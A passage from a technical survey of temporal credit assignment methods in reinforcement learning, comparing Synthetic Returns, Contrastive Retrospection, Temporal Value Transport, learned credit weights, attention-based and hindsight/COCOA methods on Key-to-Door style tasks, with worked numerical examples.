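where α and β set the relative weight of the learned and original rewards. Because the method adds the learned reward to the original one, it can count the same reward twice, unlike RUDDER. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge this but found that it caused no trouble in practice, which they attribute to the low discount factors they used.

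Each agent was trained four times on each of the controlled tasks. In the chain task, the average learned reward was high at the trigger and close to zero at the other positions. In the three plotted Key-to-Door episodes, the learned reward spikes when the agent picks up the key, then stays mostly flat and near zero while the agent collects apples and opens the door. The spike and the flat stretch together are better evidence than the spike alone, because a model that responded to every visible change would also have responded to the disappearing apples.

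The plots for Delayed Catch show one episode each from early, middle and late in training. When the agent's score was only beginning to rise, the learned reward already spiked at catches. Because the spikes appeared before the agent had learned to play well, it is more likely that the credit helped it improve. The agent reached a perfect score after 60 million steps.

A harder test uses a variant in which the door gives no reward and the key only cuts short a penalty period. The agent learned to fetch the key, and the learned reward again spiked at the pickup. But the loss covers only steps that happen, so if the door opens on the third step, the model has no data for the seven penalties the agent avoided. The spike presumably reflects a difference in the reward on the step when the door opens, so its height may not measure the key's full benefit.

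The height of the spike is also uncertain because the prediction depends only on the gate multiplied by the contributions. A gate of 1 with a contribution of 5 gives the same prediction as a gate of 0.5 with a contribution of 10, but the spike is twice as high in the second case. Raposo and colleagues say that the loss does not uniquely determine these outputs. It therefore makes more sense to score the method on where its credit peaks than on whether the amount is correct.

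### When two states predict the same reward

Suppose a lamp comes on ten steps after the agent picks up the key, and never otherwise. The lamp has no effect on the door, but it predicts the 5 points exactly as well as the pickup does. The model's prediction is correct as long as the contributions it assigns to the pickup and the lamp add up to 5.

| Contribution of the pickup | Contribution of the lamp | Predicted door reward |
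|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | −4 | 5 |

All four solutions fit the data perfectly, and more episodes of the same kind won't help to choose between them. Raposo and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, which statisticians call multicollinearity.

An agent trained on the solution that credits only the lamp may still learn to fetch the key, because picking up the key is the only way to turn on the lamp. As with the learned reward for reaching the corner, a researcher has to change the task to expose the mistake. For example, the changed task could include episodes in which the lamp comes on without a pickup or stays off after one.

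Raposo and colleagues suggest, but did not test, fitting the states in order. The earliest state would explain as much of the reward as possible, and each later state would explain only what was left. In the lamp example, this gives the pickup all 5 points. But if the lamp came on just before every pickup, the lamp would receive all the credit instead.

The gate is also limited by Raposo and colleagues' assumption that dependence on the past is sparse, meaning that earlier states matter for the reward at only one later state. Suppose a room has two keys, and the agent picks up each one independently in half its episodes. The red key opens a red door worth 5 points, and the blue key opens a blue door worth 2. The current state doesn't show which keys the agent has.

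The model has one contribution for each key and one gate for each door. It multiplies a key's contribution by a door's gate to predict how much that key adds at that door. The correct products are:

| | Red door | Blue door |
|---|---|---|
| Red key | 5 | 0 |
| Blue key | 0 | 2 |

No choice of gates and contributions produces this table. Getting the 5 and the 2 requires both gates and both contributions to be nonzero, which makes the other two products nonzero as well. The solution with the smallest squared error keeps the 5 and sets everything else to zero, so the blue key gets no credit, even with unlimited data. Raposo and colleagues describe a more general version in which the contribution depends on both the earlier and the later state. It would avoid this problem, but it needs an extra step at the end of each episode to add up the contributions.

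### Several keys for one reward

*Contrastive Retrospection* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, first released in 2022 and published in 2023) sorts episodes into successes and failures and looks for observations that distinguish them, rather than predicting rewards. The model learns a set of prototypes, vectors that each represent one kind of critical step. It compares every observation with every prototype and gives each pair a similarity score s, where 1 is a perfect match.

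For each prototype, the method takes the highest score in each episode. Training pushes that score towards 1 in successful episodes and towards 0 in failed ones. A third term in the loss encourages different prototypes to match different moments. The agent then receives a bonus when an observation matches a prototype better than any other observation within three steps of it, provided the score is high enough.

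Suppose the agent needs four keys to earn 10 points, and picks up each key independently half the time. Only one episode in 16 succeeds. On average, picking up a particular key adds 10 × 0.5³ = 1.25 points, because the agent usually lacks one of the others. But that key appears in every successful episode and in only 7 of every 15 failures.

The contrastive loss turns this difference into a clear answer. If an observation occurs in every success and in a fraction f of failures, and the prototype matches nothing else, the first two terms of the loss come to

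$$(1-s)+f\,s.$$

This is smallest at s = 1 whenever f is less than 1, so the prototype learns to match the pickup fully, even though many failed episodes also contain it. But the score doesn't reflect how much the step matters. An observation that occurs in 95% of failures would get the same score as one that never occurs in a failure. And with only 16 stored episodes of each kind, some irrelevant events will look critical by chance.

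Sun and colleagues tested the method on grid tasks with two, three and four keys, with a waiting room after each key. In the four-key task, each of four prototypes matched a different key. For each prototype, the paper shows the best-matching observation from four example episodes. In these images, the agent is already outside the door of the key room and the key is gone. The prototypes clearly distinguish the keys, but they match best slightly after the pickup, so a strict top-step hit rate would count many of these matches as misses.

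The agent learned all three tasks quickly. After Sun and colleagues subtracted the time it needed to find the extra keys, its learning time stayed roughly constant as the number of keys increased. In their tests, RUDDER, Synthetic Returns and Temporal Value Transport solved the task with one key, but their performance fell sharply with more. An agent designed for thorough exploration failed in the same way, which makes it less likely that the other methods failed only because they rarely found the keys.

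The waiting rooms contain no apples, so the comparison tests long delays and several decisive actions but not distracting rewards. Sun and colleagues also define success as leaving through the final door, so they give the method the outcome that matters. If they had defined success as a high return in a task where apple rewards varied, many episodes would have counted as successes because of lucky apples. They acknowledge that needing a definition of success is a limitation, as is having to choose the number of prototypes in advance.

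In one variation, the method had only three prototypes for four keys, and the agent still solved the task. Good performance therefore does not show that a method has found every decisive action.

Their three-dimensional Orange Tree task resembles the decoy-key control. The agent sees a flat object, such as a box or table, and a round or spiky one, and can pick up only one of them. After a wait, it needs the flat object to stand on to reach an orange. One prototype consistently matched picking up a flat object, whatever its colour or type. It still did so when the object was black, a colour the agent had never seen on objects in training, and when the room's colours were changed. This is good evidence that the prototype responded to flatness rather than to an object disappearing, although the published examples again come from a few episodes.

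### Reward models that should stay flat at the key

Some learned rewards are correct only if they don't rise when the agent picks up the key. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) trains models to recover the original reward from a single label per episode, the episode's return. Its motivation is that a person rating a video of an agent may judge a late event differently because of an earlier one.

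In the Key task, the agent moves around a map for up to 100 steps. It earns reward for time spent in a treasure zone, but only after visiting a key zone. The state gives the agent's position but not whether it has the key, so the reward model has to track whether the agent has visited the key zone. The correct learned reward is zero in the key zone and positive in the treasure zone once the agent has visited the key zone.

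Early and colleagues compared four models. One processes each step separately, without memory, and the other three use an LSTM. The difference model predicts the return directly, and its per-step rewards are the differences between predictions for successive parts of the episode, much as in RUDDER. The summing model outputs a reward at each step, and these rewards have to add up to the return. The last model also sums rewards, but its output layer receives the current step directly as well as the LSTM's memory. The table gives the mean squared errors, averaged over ten repeats.

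| Model | Error in the return | Error in the per-step reward |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Difference model | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Summing model | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Summing model with direct view of the step | 0.391 | 0.001 |

The difference model predicted returns best but predicted rewards hardly better than the memoryless model. Early and colleagues attribute this to training without the per-step rewards. The score also favours the summing models because it compares predictions with the original reward, so even a sensible redistribution by the difference model would count as an error.

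The memoryless model's reward error looks small only because most steps have no reward. For example, if its predictions were off by 0.4 points in the same direction on each of seven treasure steps and correct elsewhere, the mean squared error over 100 steps would be about 0.011, but the squared error in the return would be about 7.8.

The LSTM's internal state gives more direct evidence. Early and colleagues limited it to two numbers so that they could plot it, and the points for steps with and without the key form separate groups. The plot is from the run with the most accurate rewards, so it doesn't show how consistently the separation appears across runs.

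They also trained agents on the learned rewards and gave them the model's internal state as an extra observation, which serves the same purpose as a "has key" flag. Agents with the best model came closest to the performance of agents given both the true reward and the true hidden information. Agents given the true reward without the hidden information did poorly, so good rewards alone were not enough in these tasks.

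All the labels came from the known reward function, not from people. To imitate human error, Early and colleagues swapped labels between episodes. In the Key task, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best model did as badly as the memoryless one with clean labels. Human errors may be harder to handle than random swaps, because people can make the same mistake repeatedly. If raters consistently liked episodes in which the agent passed a lamp, the model would learn to reward passing the lamp.

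### Asking a language model for the cause

A language model can suggest a cause without first learning from thousands of episodes. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a record of an episode and asks which earlier events explain each outcome. The model returns a list of events with weights, and a separate program moves the reward to those events in proportion to their weights, keeping the total reward the same.

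If the model's explanation for the door's 10 points gives a weight of 0.8 to the pickup and 0.2 to walking down the corridor, the program assigns them 8 and 2 points. It can then repeat the process for those two events. At this second stage, any event that the model has explained passes on all its reward. If the model's explanation for the pickup is that the agent had walked to the corner, the 8 points move to the corner and the pickup has none left. The number of stages can therefore determine whether the learned reward rises at the key, even when every explanation is reasonable.

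The program also has no reward to redistribute when an episode earns none. An agent that leaves the key behind therefore gets zero at every step, whereas the exact redistribution in the earlier example gives −1.8 for that choice. The learning algorithm has to compare failures with successes to infer how much leaving the key behind lowers the return.

Corcoll and colleagues report several checks against known causes, but none of them measures how often the model assigns reward to the right step. In Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials to make tools, they plot three episodes with a return of 4 points each. After two stages, some of the reward has moved to placing a table and making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needed before it could collect stone. The largest share, about 1.6 to 1.8 points, goes to collecting wood. These assignments make sense given the rules of the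 game, but three episodes are too few to give a reliable hit rate.

WordCraft, a game in which the agent combines items to make new ones, allows a closer comparison because its recipes are known. Corcoll and colleagues built an ideal explainer from the true recipes. On the harder version of the game, agents trained with the language model's explanations scored almost as well as those trained with the ideal explainer, while the other methods learned little. This is fairly strong evidence that the explanations were useful, but weaker evidence that they were correct, since the comparison uses the agents' returns and not the explanations.

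In a simulated video service, the model had to infer why users leave. A hidden rule ends a session when a recommended video has too much in common with recent ones. The model correctly identified repetition as the cause but proposed checking only the last five videos. Sessions lasted about 12 of a possible 30 recommendations with this check and 8 without it, so five videos were evidently too few. The agent used the check to block videos, not to redistribute reward, so this experiment tests the model's understanding of the environment more than its assignment of credit.

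The method's performance also depends on meaningful names. In a film-recommendation task, it did worse when Corcoll and colleagues anonymized the item names. In a video task where the model received mostly anonymous identifiers, the method did worse than training on the ordinary step-by-step rewards. The researchers suggest that the model can't use its prior knowledge without names.

The standard version of Key-to-Door would be a poor test of the method. A language model already knows that keys open doors, so it could identify picking up the key as the decisive action without looking at the rewards. A better test would call the key a blue stone and the door an arch, add a red stone that does nothing, and swap the roles of the stones in half the tasks. The model would then have to work out from the episodes which stone opens the arch.

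## Learned attention and pairwise weights tested on whether they link the reward to its cause

A learned reward gives each step one number, which doesn't show which later reward the step helped to earn. Some methods produce a number for each pair of an earlier and a later step. In Key-to-Door, the number linking picking up the key to opening the door should be high, and the number linking it to collecting an apple should be low. Some methods train these numbers as credit weights. Others take them from attention, a mechanism that weights a neural network's stored items by how well they match what the network is processing now. A high attention weight doesn't necessarily mean that the step caused the reward.

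### Sending value back through memory

Temporal Value Transport, the method of Hung and colleagues, uses attention to decide where credit should go. At every step, the agent writes a summary of its situation to a new row of an external memory. To read from the memory, it produces a search vector and compares it with the rows. The 50 best matches then receive the weights

$$w[j]=\frac{e^{\beta c_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta c_i}},$$

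where c_j, between −1 and 1, measures how well row j matches. The agent also produces the read strength β, which determines how sharply the weights concentrate on the best match. Suppose one row matches perfectly (c = 1) and the other 49 are unrelated (c = 0). The matching row gets 13% of the weight at a strength of 2 and 75% at a strength of 5.

A strong read triggers the transport. Whenever the strength rises above a threshold of 2, the method finds the step t′ at which it peaks and changes the rewards of earlier steps:

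$$r_t \leftarrow r_t+\alpha\,w_{t'}[t]\,\hat V_{t'+1}\qquad\text{if } t<t'-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here w_{t′}[t] is the weight that the read gave to the row from step t, and V̂ is the agent's prediction of its discounted return. The prediction comes from the step after the read because that is the first one that can use the recalled information. With α = 0.9 and γ = 0.96, the rule sends nothing to the 25 steps just before the read, which ordinary discounting can reach. (One equation in the supplement prints the inequality the wrong way round, but the pseudocode has it right.)

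For example, if an agent with the key predicts a return of 8 points at the door and recalls the pickup with a weight of 0.75, the method adds 0.9 × 0.75 × 8 = 5.4 points to the reward at the pickup step. The agent learns as if the environment had given it those points in the key room. An agent without the key learns to predict a return of about zero at the door, so the method adds almost nothing to its earlier rewards.

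It makes more sense to check which steps receive this credit than how large it is. The agent has three independent read mechanisms, and if all three recalled the pickup, the pickup would receive the points three times.

The rule also sends back the whole predicted return, including rewards that the recalled step did not affect. An agent that collects 36 apples at an even pace earns 0.4 points per step, so in the middle of the apple room it should predict a discounted return of about 0.4/(1 − 0.96) = 10 points, which equals the door's reward. If the agent recalled the key room strongly at that moment, it would credit the key room for reward that comes from the apples. Hung and colleagues discourage such reads with a small penalty on read strengths above the threshold.

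### Where the transported value went

The agent with value transport learned to fetch the key in the standard version of the task, where the other agents failed. At γ = 0.96, points that arrive 100 steps after the pickup add only 1.7% of their value to the return at the pickup. Points sent to the middle of the apple room would therefore have taught the agent almost nothing about the key, unless another read passed them further back. At least some of the value must have reached the key room or the steps soon after it.

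The evidence about individual steps comes from Active Visual Match, where the agent has to look for a coloured square. Hung and colleagues coloured the agent's path in one episode by the read weights from the final room, and the highest weights fell on steps where the agent was facing the square. Over 20 episodes, the predicted value in the first phase was higher than the discounted return the agent received from the environment. The same agent without transport showed no such gap. The gap confirms that value reached the first phase, but it doesn't show which of the 75 steps in that phase received it.

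The timing during training also fits the proposed mechanism. On average, the strongest read in each episode crossed the threshold before the agent reliably earned the matching reward. If the reads had become strong only afterwards, they could not have explained how the agent learned to search.

The evidence for Key-to-Door itself is Hung and colleagues' analysis of how sensitive the predicted value was to each pixel in two images from the first room. The key stood out clearly, so the agent had evidently learned that a visible key matters. But the key is visible only before the agent picks it up, and the analysis concerns the value prediction, not the read weights. The result would probably look much the same if the credit had gone to a step shortly after the pickup.

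The key and the door were both black, so a control experiment tested whether the agent recalled the key only because it looked like the door. The agent solved the task just as easily with a blue key. This rules out matching by colour, but the agent might still have recalled any conspicuous change in the first room, which a decoy key would test.

In Key-to-Door-to-Match, value has to be passed back in stages. The agent with transport solved this task reliably, while the others chose at chance level in the last room and did not pursue the key. The transport agent's predicted value rose above the actual discounted return in both the key room and the colour room. The two rises were similar in size, as expected when each transport keeps 90% of the value.

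Value transport can also hurt performance on tasks that don't need it. Hung and colleagues tried three such tasks, with five training runs each. The agent with transport did as well as the same agent without it at collecting mushrooms, and slightly worse at finding its way back to a goal. In a task that required remembering which direction went with each image, it learned more slowly and reached a lower final score. The main text mentions only one of these two drops, but the captions in the supplement describe both. The agent with transport still did better than the agents with simpler memories.

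### Weights trained to speed up learning

Zheng and colleagues learn credit weights directly, without relying on what the agent recalls. They replace the return with

$$G_t=\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} f(S_t,S_k,k-t)\,R_k,$$

where f, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward at state S_k counts towards an action in state S_t. Ordinary discounting is the special case f = γ^{k−t−1}, in which only the delay matters. Because f can also depend on the two states, it can be high for the door and low for an apple that comes much sooner.

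The method learns the weights without using the correct ones as training targets. It updates the policy using the current weights, runs new episodes with the updated policy, and calculates how a small change in the weights would have increased the ordinary return. The training therefore favours weights that help the agent learn, and any resemblance to the true causes is a by-product.

In the branching task, where a series of early choices determines many later rewards, the learned weights came to closely resemble the 0/1 reference table. They started near 0.5, then rose where the table has a 1 and fell where it has a 0. This pattern is better evidence than a spike in a few episodes because it covers many pairs, including pairs that should get no credit. But Zheng and colleagues compare the tables as coloured grids and give no error score.

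They produced this table by repeatedly resetting the policy to a random one and training it for 16 updates each time, so the weights are those that help a policy early in training.

For Key-to-Door, the reference is a grid of the handcrafted weights mentioned earlier, with a row and a column for each of the 120 timesteps. For actions in the key room, the weight on the door reward shrinks by a factor of 0.92 for each step spent in the door room. Within the apple room and the door room, the weights follow ordinary discounting at 0.92, which helps the agent learn to collect apples.

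Zheng and colleagues compared the methods in nine settings of the apple rewards, with ten training runs in each. The agent with handcrafted weights learned to open the door fastest, generally followed by the agent with learned weights on rewards. Better tuning probably doesn't explain the handcrafted agent's lead, because the researchers did no separate hyperparameter search for it. They tuned the other methods on one setting and used the same hyperparameters for the other eight. The learned weights generally kept their lead over the competing methods when a random action replaced the agent's choice 10% of the time.

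One competing method learned a single weight for each reward instead of one for each pair. It came third in the door phase but did poorly overall. The reward from an apple should have no weight in crediting actions in the key room but a large weight in crediting the steps that lead to the apple, and a single weight can't do both. A simplified version of RUDDER also learned slowly. It left out some features of the original, partly because noise in the returns made them unreliable, so its result is weak evidence against RUDDER itself.

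The learned grid for the middle setting largely resembles the handcrafted one, but this doesn't show that the method found the pickup. The handcrafted grid gives every step in the key room the same weight on the door reward, even steps after the agent has taken the key. A perfect copy would therefore identify the pickup among the room's 15 steps no better than chance (6.7%).

The weights determine which rewards each step counts, but the pickup stands out only once the agent subtracts the return it expected. In the earlier example, where an agent with the key opens the door 90% of the time, the expected return jumps from 1.8 to 9 points at the pickup. Later steps in the key room still count the door's reward in full, but they have no advantage on average because the agent already expects that reward.

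### When the most useful weights differ from the reference

Zheng and colleagues also tested the weights from the branching task by freezing them, training new policies with them, and counting the episodes needed to reach 95% of the maximum score. Over five runs, policies trained with the learned weights reached this score at least as fast as those trained with the handcrafted table, and both were faster than policies trained with ordinary returns. The advantage over ordinary returns grew with the depth of the task. These counts exclude the many episodes used to learn the weights, so they measure the quality of the weights, not the total number of episodes the method needs.

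The learned weights matched the handcrafted table only imperfectly but outperformed it, so the table was not ideal. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the learned weights had adapted to how the policy changes during training. This seems plausible, since a table of true dependencies contains no information about what a partly trained agent still needs to learn.

The closeness of learned weights to the reference has to be measured separately from their usefulness. If a method learned exactly half of every weight in the 0/1 table, its error on every 1 would be 0.5, but the weighted returns would all shrink by half and the updates would favour the same actions. If advantages were also rescaled to a standard size before each update, as in the Key-to-Door experiments, halving the weights would make practically no difference.

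The discrepancy is larger in a second version of the method, which weights prediction errors instead of rewards. The prediction error at a step is the reward plus the change in predicted return (with the new prediction discounted if γ is below 1). The errors that should count towards the pickup depend on how good the predictions are. An episode in which the example agent takes the key and opens the door shows this.

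| Value prediction | Error at the pickup | Error at the door | Best weights for the pickup action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 7.2 | 1 | 1 on the pickup, 0 on the door |
| Always zero | 0 | 10 | 1 on the door |

The correct weights for accurate predictions are almost the opposite of those for useless ones, even though the key causes the reward in both cases. When predictions are accurate, the error at the pickup equals the advantage exactly. The error at the door averages zero over many episodes, so including it would only add noise. When predictions are useless, the key's effect appears only at the door.

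In the branching task, the learned weights on prediction errors were high in the first phase, which has no rewards. To find out why, Zheng and colleagues fixed the value predictions by hand. With correct predictions, the weights concentrated on the part of the task before the rewards. When the researchers set the predictions for the early states to zero, the weights moved to later steps. With no useful predictions left, the weights on prediction errors looked much like the weights on rewards. Scoring all of these weights against the 0/1 table would therefore mark sensible ones as wrong.

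The flexibility had mixed results on other benchmarks. Across 49 Atari games, the agent with weights on prediction errors beat the standard actor-critic agent in 30, lost in 14 and tied in 5. One of the two weighting methods had the lowest regret in six of seven groups of small diagnostic tasks. Regret is the total reward lost during training compared with the best policy.

The differences in the two umbrella groups are surprisingly small, however, given that the umbrella problem inspired the method.

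| Total regret (lower is better) | Umbrella, varying length | Umbrella, varying distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard actor-critic | 38,050 | 37,524 |
| Weights on prediction errors | 37,973 | 37,226 |
| Weights on rewards | 38,168 | 36,554 |

The largest improvement is 2.6%, with three runs per task. The weights clearly helped in Key-to-Door, but these figures give little reason to expect a similar gain in every task with a delayed consequence.

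### Attention in models that predict rewards or actions

Attention can also assign credit when the agent does not read from memory while acting. In *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Ferret, Marinier and colleagues (2019) proposed learning the links between actions and rewards in one task and reusing them in another. According to *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), a separate model learns to predict the sign of the reward. Its attention weights then provide additional rewards for an agent learning a new task, and these rewards are meant to leave the best policy unchanged.

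In Key-to-Door, a model with learned attention would have to attend to the key room to predict whether the door will give a reward. Reusing that attention in a room with a different layout would be a fair test of whether the model has learned to recognise the key or only the key's usual position.

A model that predicts only the sign of the reward can also miss some of the credit. In Two Negative Keys, every outcome is a penalty, so the model could predict the sign perfectly without learning which key is better. It would need to attend to the keys only if it had to predict the size of the penalty.

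*Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) used a Transformer, a network built around attention, to divide an episode's total reward among its steps. This helped agents learn simulated movement tasks faster. The paper suggests that the attention could also help identify the important states and actions. This caution is appropriate because walking has no single decisive action to check the claim against.

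The Decision Transformer of Chen and colleagues predicts actions instead of rewards. It is trained on recorded episodes to choose an action given the past and the return still to come, and at test time the researcher specifies a high return. The success rates on their version of Key-to-Door, which has no apples, were as follows.

| Method | 1,000 recorded episodes | 10,000 recorded episodes |
|---|---|---|
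| Decision Transformer | 71.8% | 94.6% |
| Imitating only the successful episodes | 69.9% | 95.1% |
| Conservative Q-Learning, a temporal-difference method | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Imitating all episodes | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Acting at random | 3.1% | 3.1% |

The temporal-difference method barely improved with ten times as much data, so its main problem was probably not a shortage of examples. Chen and colleagues attribute its poor result to the long delay. Imitating the successful episodes worked as well as the Decision Transformer, so the Decision Transformer's high success rate is not evidence that its attention picked out the key.

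To examine the attention, Chen and colleagues trained a variant that also predicts the return. Its predicted chance of success changed with events during the episode. A plot of one successful episode, with the attention from all timesteps superimposed, shows high weights near the pickup and near the door.

This plot needs a baseline because it favors early steps. Each step can attend only to itself and earlier steps, so early steps can receive attention from more of the episode. If each step in a 100-step episode spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier steps, the total attention received would be about 5.2 for step 1, 0.7 for step 50 and 0.01 for step 100. This bias can't explain the high weights near the door, but it could contribute to those near the key. Comparing the pickup with other steps in the key room, over many episodes, would largely remove this bias.

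### Weights learned from human preferences

In the methods so far, the environment supplies the reward that the weights have to explain. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, learned weights from people's judgments of which of two short recordings, or segments, of an agent was better. For each segment, the model produces a learned reward r̂_t and a weight w_t at every step. The probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 0 is

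$$P(1\succ 0)=\frac{e^{\sum_t w^1_t\hat r^1_t}}{e^{\sum_t w^0_t\hat r^0_t}+e^{\sum_t w^1_t\hat r^1_t}}.$$

Each step's weight is the average attention it receives from all the steps in the segment, so the weights add up to 1. The weighting is meant to account for the fact that people may base their judgment on a few memorable moments.

Kim and colleagues provided the preference labels themselves. The rewards their model learned were evidently useful. In a set of tasks where a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze, agents trained on these rewards had an average normalised score of 49, compared with 20 for a memoryless reward model, 24 for an LSTM reward model and 59 for the benchmark's own reward.

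These scores are weak evidence about the weights, though, because the agents were trained only on r̂_t and never received the weights. The three reward models also differ in more than their weighting, so the better score might come from the Transformer's use of context.

The evidence for the weights is a plot of two segments from one maze. In the successful segment, the weight spikes when the robot turns right towards the goal. In the failed one, it spikes when the robot flips over. Kim and colleagues reasonably call these critical events, but they identified them by eye. Because nobody had specified beforehand which moment decided the preference, the match is weak evidence: people can often find something important near a spike.

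As in Synthetic Returns, the prediction depends only on a product, here the weight times the reward, so the two can't be fully separated. If flipping over should lower a segment's score by 2, a weight of 0.5 with a reward of −4 fits as well as a weight of 0.1 with a reward of −20. The difference affects the agent, which would receive a penalty of 4 in the first case and 20 in the second. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 reduces this ambiguity but does not remove it.

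A test with a known answer would be easy to set up. A programmed rater could always prefer the segment in which the agent picks up a key, and the researcher could then compare the weights with the log. Kim and colleagues used a programmed rater, but it preferred the segment with the higher total reward, counting all steps equally. They used its labels to compare the performance of the trained agents.

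### Does attention identify the cause?

In Passive Visual Match, the agent sees the coloured square whatever it does, so the steps when it sees the square deserve no credit. Attention still falls on them. In the final room, the agent concentrates its reads on the first few steps of the episode, when it was looking at the square. The read pattern closely resembles that in Active Visual Match, where searching for the square matters. A researcher could not tell from the attention weights alone which of the two tasks needs credit for early actions.

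Attention can also fall on a later sign of the cause. In the original Key-to-Door, any of the 15 images with the black rectangle shows that the agent has the key, which is all it needs to know to predict the door's reward.

With Temporal Value Transport, this mistake would hardly matter. If the agent spread its reads evenly over the 15 steps after the pickup, the discounted return at the pickup would still include about 73% of the transported value, so the agent would learn to fetch the key almost as well as if it had recalled the pickup itself. If it instead recalled a sign that appeared 100 steps later, the return would include only 1.7%, and the agent would probably not learn. Success on the task therefore doesn't show whether the agent recalled the pickup or a sign that closely followed it.

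A step may receive a high attention weight because the network stored the relevant information there, even if the event happened much earlier. In Hung and colleagues' agent, each memory row includes information from the agent's running summary and from earlier reads, so a row from the apple room may record that the agent has the key. The Preference Transformer has the same property, because its attention compares summaries that each cover the segment up to a given step.

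As with the lamp in the earlier example, researchers can separate the pickup from the rectangle by training the agent on episodes in which only one of the two occurs. An agent that still attended to the rectangle would then predict the door's reward poorly. To find out where the network stored the information, they could erase the pickup's memory row just before the agent reaches the door. If the predicted return didn't change, the agent must have been getting the information elsewhere.

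Erasing a memory row shows what the prediction depends on, but it does not change the environment, so the door still opens. In Passive Visual Match, erasing the memory of the colour would impair the agent's choice even though none of its early actions affected the reward. To learn whether an action caused the reward, a researcher has to compare what happens after that action with what would have happened after a different one.

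## Hindsight and counterfactual estimates of an action's contribution

The most direct way to measure an action's contribution is to replay the episode with a different action and compare the outcomes, but this requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. Several methods use ordinary episodes instead. They take an event that happened later, such as the door opening, and estimate how much more likely the early action made it.

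### The contribution coefficient

Let u be an outcome that comes some time after action a in state s. The contribution coefficient is

$$w(s,a,u)=\frac{P(u\mid s,a)}{P(u\mid s)}-1,$$

where the denominator is the probability of the outcome when the agent simply follows its policy. In the running example, the agent takes the key with probability 0.2 and then opens the door with probability 0.9, so the door opens in 18% of episodes. The coefficient is 0.9/0.18 − 1 = 4 for taking the key and 0/0.18 − 1 = −1 for leaving it. An action that has no effect on the door gets 0, because the two probabilities are equal.

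The advantage equals the probability of the outcome times the coefficient times the reward, which is 0.18 × 4 × 10 = 7.2 points for taking the key and 0.18 × (−1) × 10 = −1.8 points for leaving it. These are averages over episodes. In a single episode where the door opens, the method credits the pickup with 4 × 10 = 40 points, and in all other episodes the door contributes nothing. The reference value for credit in one successful episode is therefore 40, not 7.2.

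It is hard to predict the distant future from an early action, but Bayes' rule turns the problem around:

$$w(s,a,u)=\frac{P(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)}-1.$$

If the door opened, the agent must have taken the key, so the coefficient is 1/0.2 − 1 = 4, as before. The agent now needs only a classifier to estimate which action it took, given the state at the time and what happened later. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) introduced this approach in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* and called the classifier's target the hindsight distribution.

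The method also learns about actions that the agent did not take. From the same successful episode, it assigns 40 points to picking up the key and −10 to leaving it. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested this on a chain of states where one action at each step jumps straight to the goal. When the policy rarely chose the jump, their method estimated the jump's advantage more accurately than the standard method did from the same number of episodes.

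### When the later state shows the key

The main version of Hindsight Credit Assignment uses the state in which a reward arrives as the outcome u. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested it on a small task with a delayed consequence. The agent makes one choice, passes through states with random rewards, and ends in a good or a bad state depending on that choice. Over 100 runs, this version performed best as the noise increased. But the middle states looked the same after either choice, so the correct coefficient for every random reward was zero.

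Adding a "has key" flag to the state changes the coefficients. If the agent collects an apple worth 5 points while the flag is on, it must have taken the key, so the coefficient for the pickup is 4 and the apple adds 20 points to the pickup's credit. If the flag is off, the coefficient is −1 and the apple subtracts 5 points. These contributions cancel on average, since 0.2 × 20 = 0.8 × 5, but in any one episode every apple appears to depend on the key.

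*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) identifies these false contributions as a general weakness and proves that if every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the method gives exactly the same update as a plain policy gradient. A flag is the most obvious cause, but detailed images and exact positions also reveal much of what the agent did earlier, and the agent needs that detail to act well.

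The Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA) family of methods instead uses a description of the reward itself as the outcome. One member uses the size of the reward. Another trains a network to predict rewards and uses its learned features, which can distinguish an apple from the treasure behind the door. An apple gives the same reward with or without the key, so the correct coefficient for picking up the key is zero when the outcome is an apple's reward.

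The signal-to-noise ratio for the choice about the key shows how much this matters. The table assumes exact coefficients, the example agent with a flag, and the apples from Zheng and colleagues' standard setting, which give 52.5 points on average with a variance of 1,094.

| Credit given to the choice about the key | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Coefficients from a state that shows the key | 0.003 |
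| Full return, minus its average | 0.011 |
| Coefficients from the object that gave the reward | 0.22 |
| Exact advantage | 0.44 |

The state-based version does worse than an ordinary return with its average subtracted, because it keeps all the apple rewards and subtracts nothing. For the door's reward alone, both sets of coefficients give the same update as a plain policy gradient, since every success includes the pickup. All of the improvement from 0.003 to 0.22 comes from excluding the apple rewards.

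Harutyunyan and colleagues also proposed a version that uses the episode's whole return as the outcome. It scales the return Z by 1 − π(a | s)/P(a | s, Z), and it is exact only if every action could have produced every return. Key-to-Door without apples breaks this condition, because an agent that leaves the key can't earn 10 points. The formula still correctly assigns 7.2 points to taking the key, but it assigns 0 to leaving it instead of −1.8. When the points from apples vary, the returns overlap more, but the method then has to separate the key's effect from the noise in the total return.

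### COCOA on a one-dimensional Key-to-Door

Meulemans and colleagues reduced Key-to-Door to a straight track. The agent can pick up the key at the first step, then meets apples of varying value, and finally reaches a door with a treasure behind it. The task is small enough to calculate the policy gradient and the coefficients exactly, so they could test the formulas with the true coefficients before training a network to estimate them.

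With 100 steps between the key and the door, COCOA solved the task almost immediately when given exact coefficients. It did as well as an agent that knew the exact expected return of every action. The two older hindsight methods did barely better than a plain policy gradient, and neither learned to pick up the key consistently. They also had exact inputs, so their failure can't be due to a badly trained network.

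In 30 runs where networks had to learn the inputs, both versions of COCOA still needed less experience than the other methods. The agent that relied on expected returns lost its advantage because it now had to learn the value of the apples and the treasure together, whereas COCOA has to learn only which choices affect which rewards.

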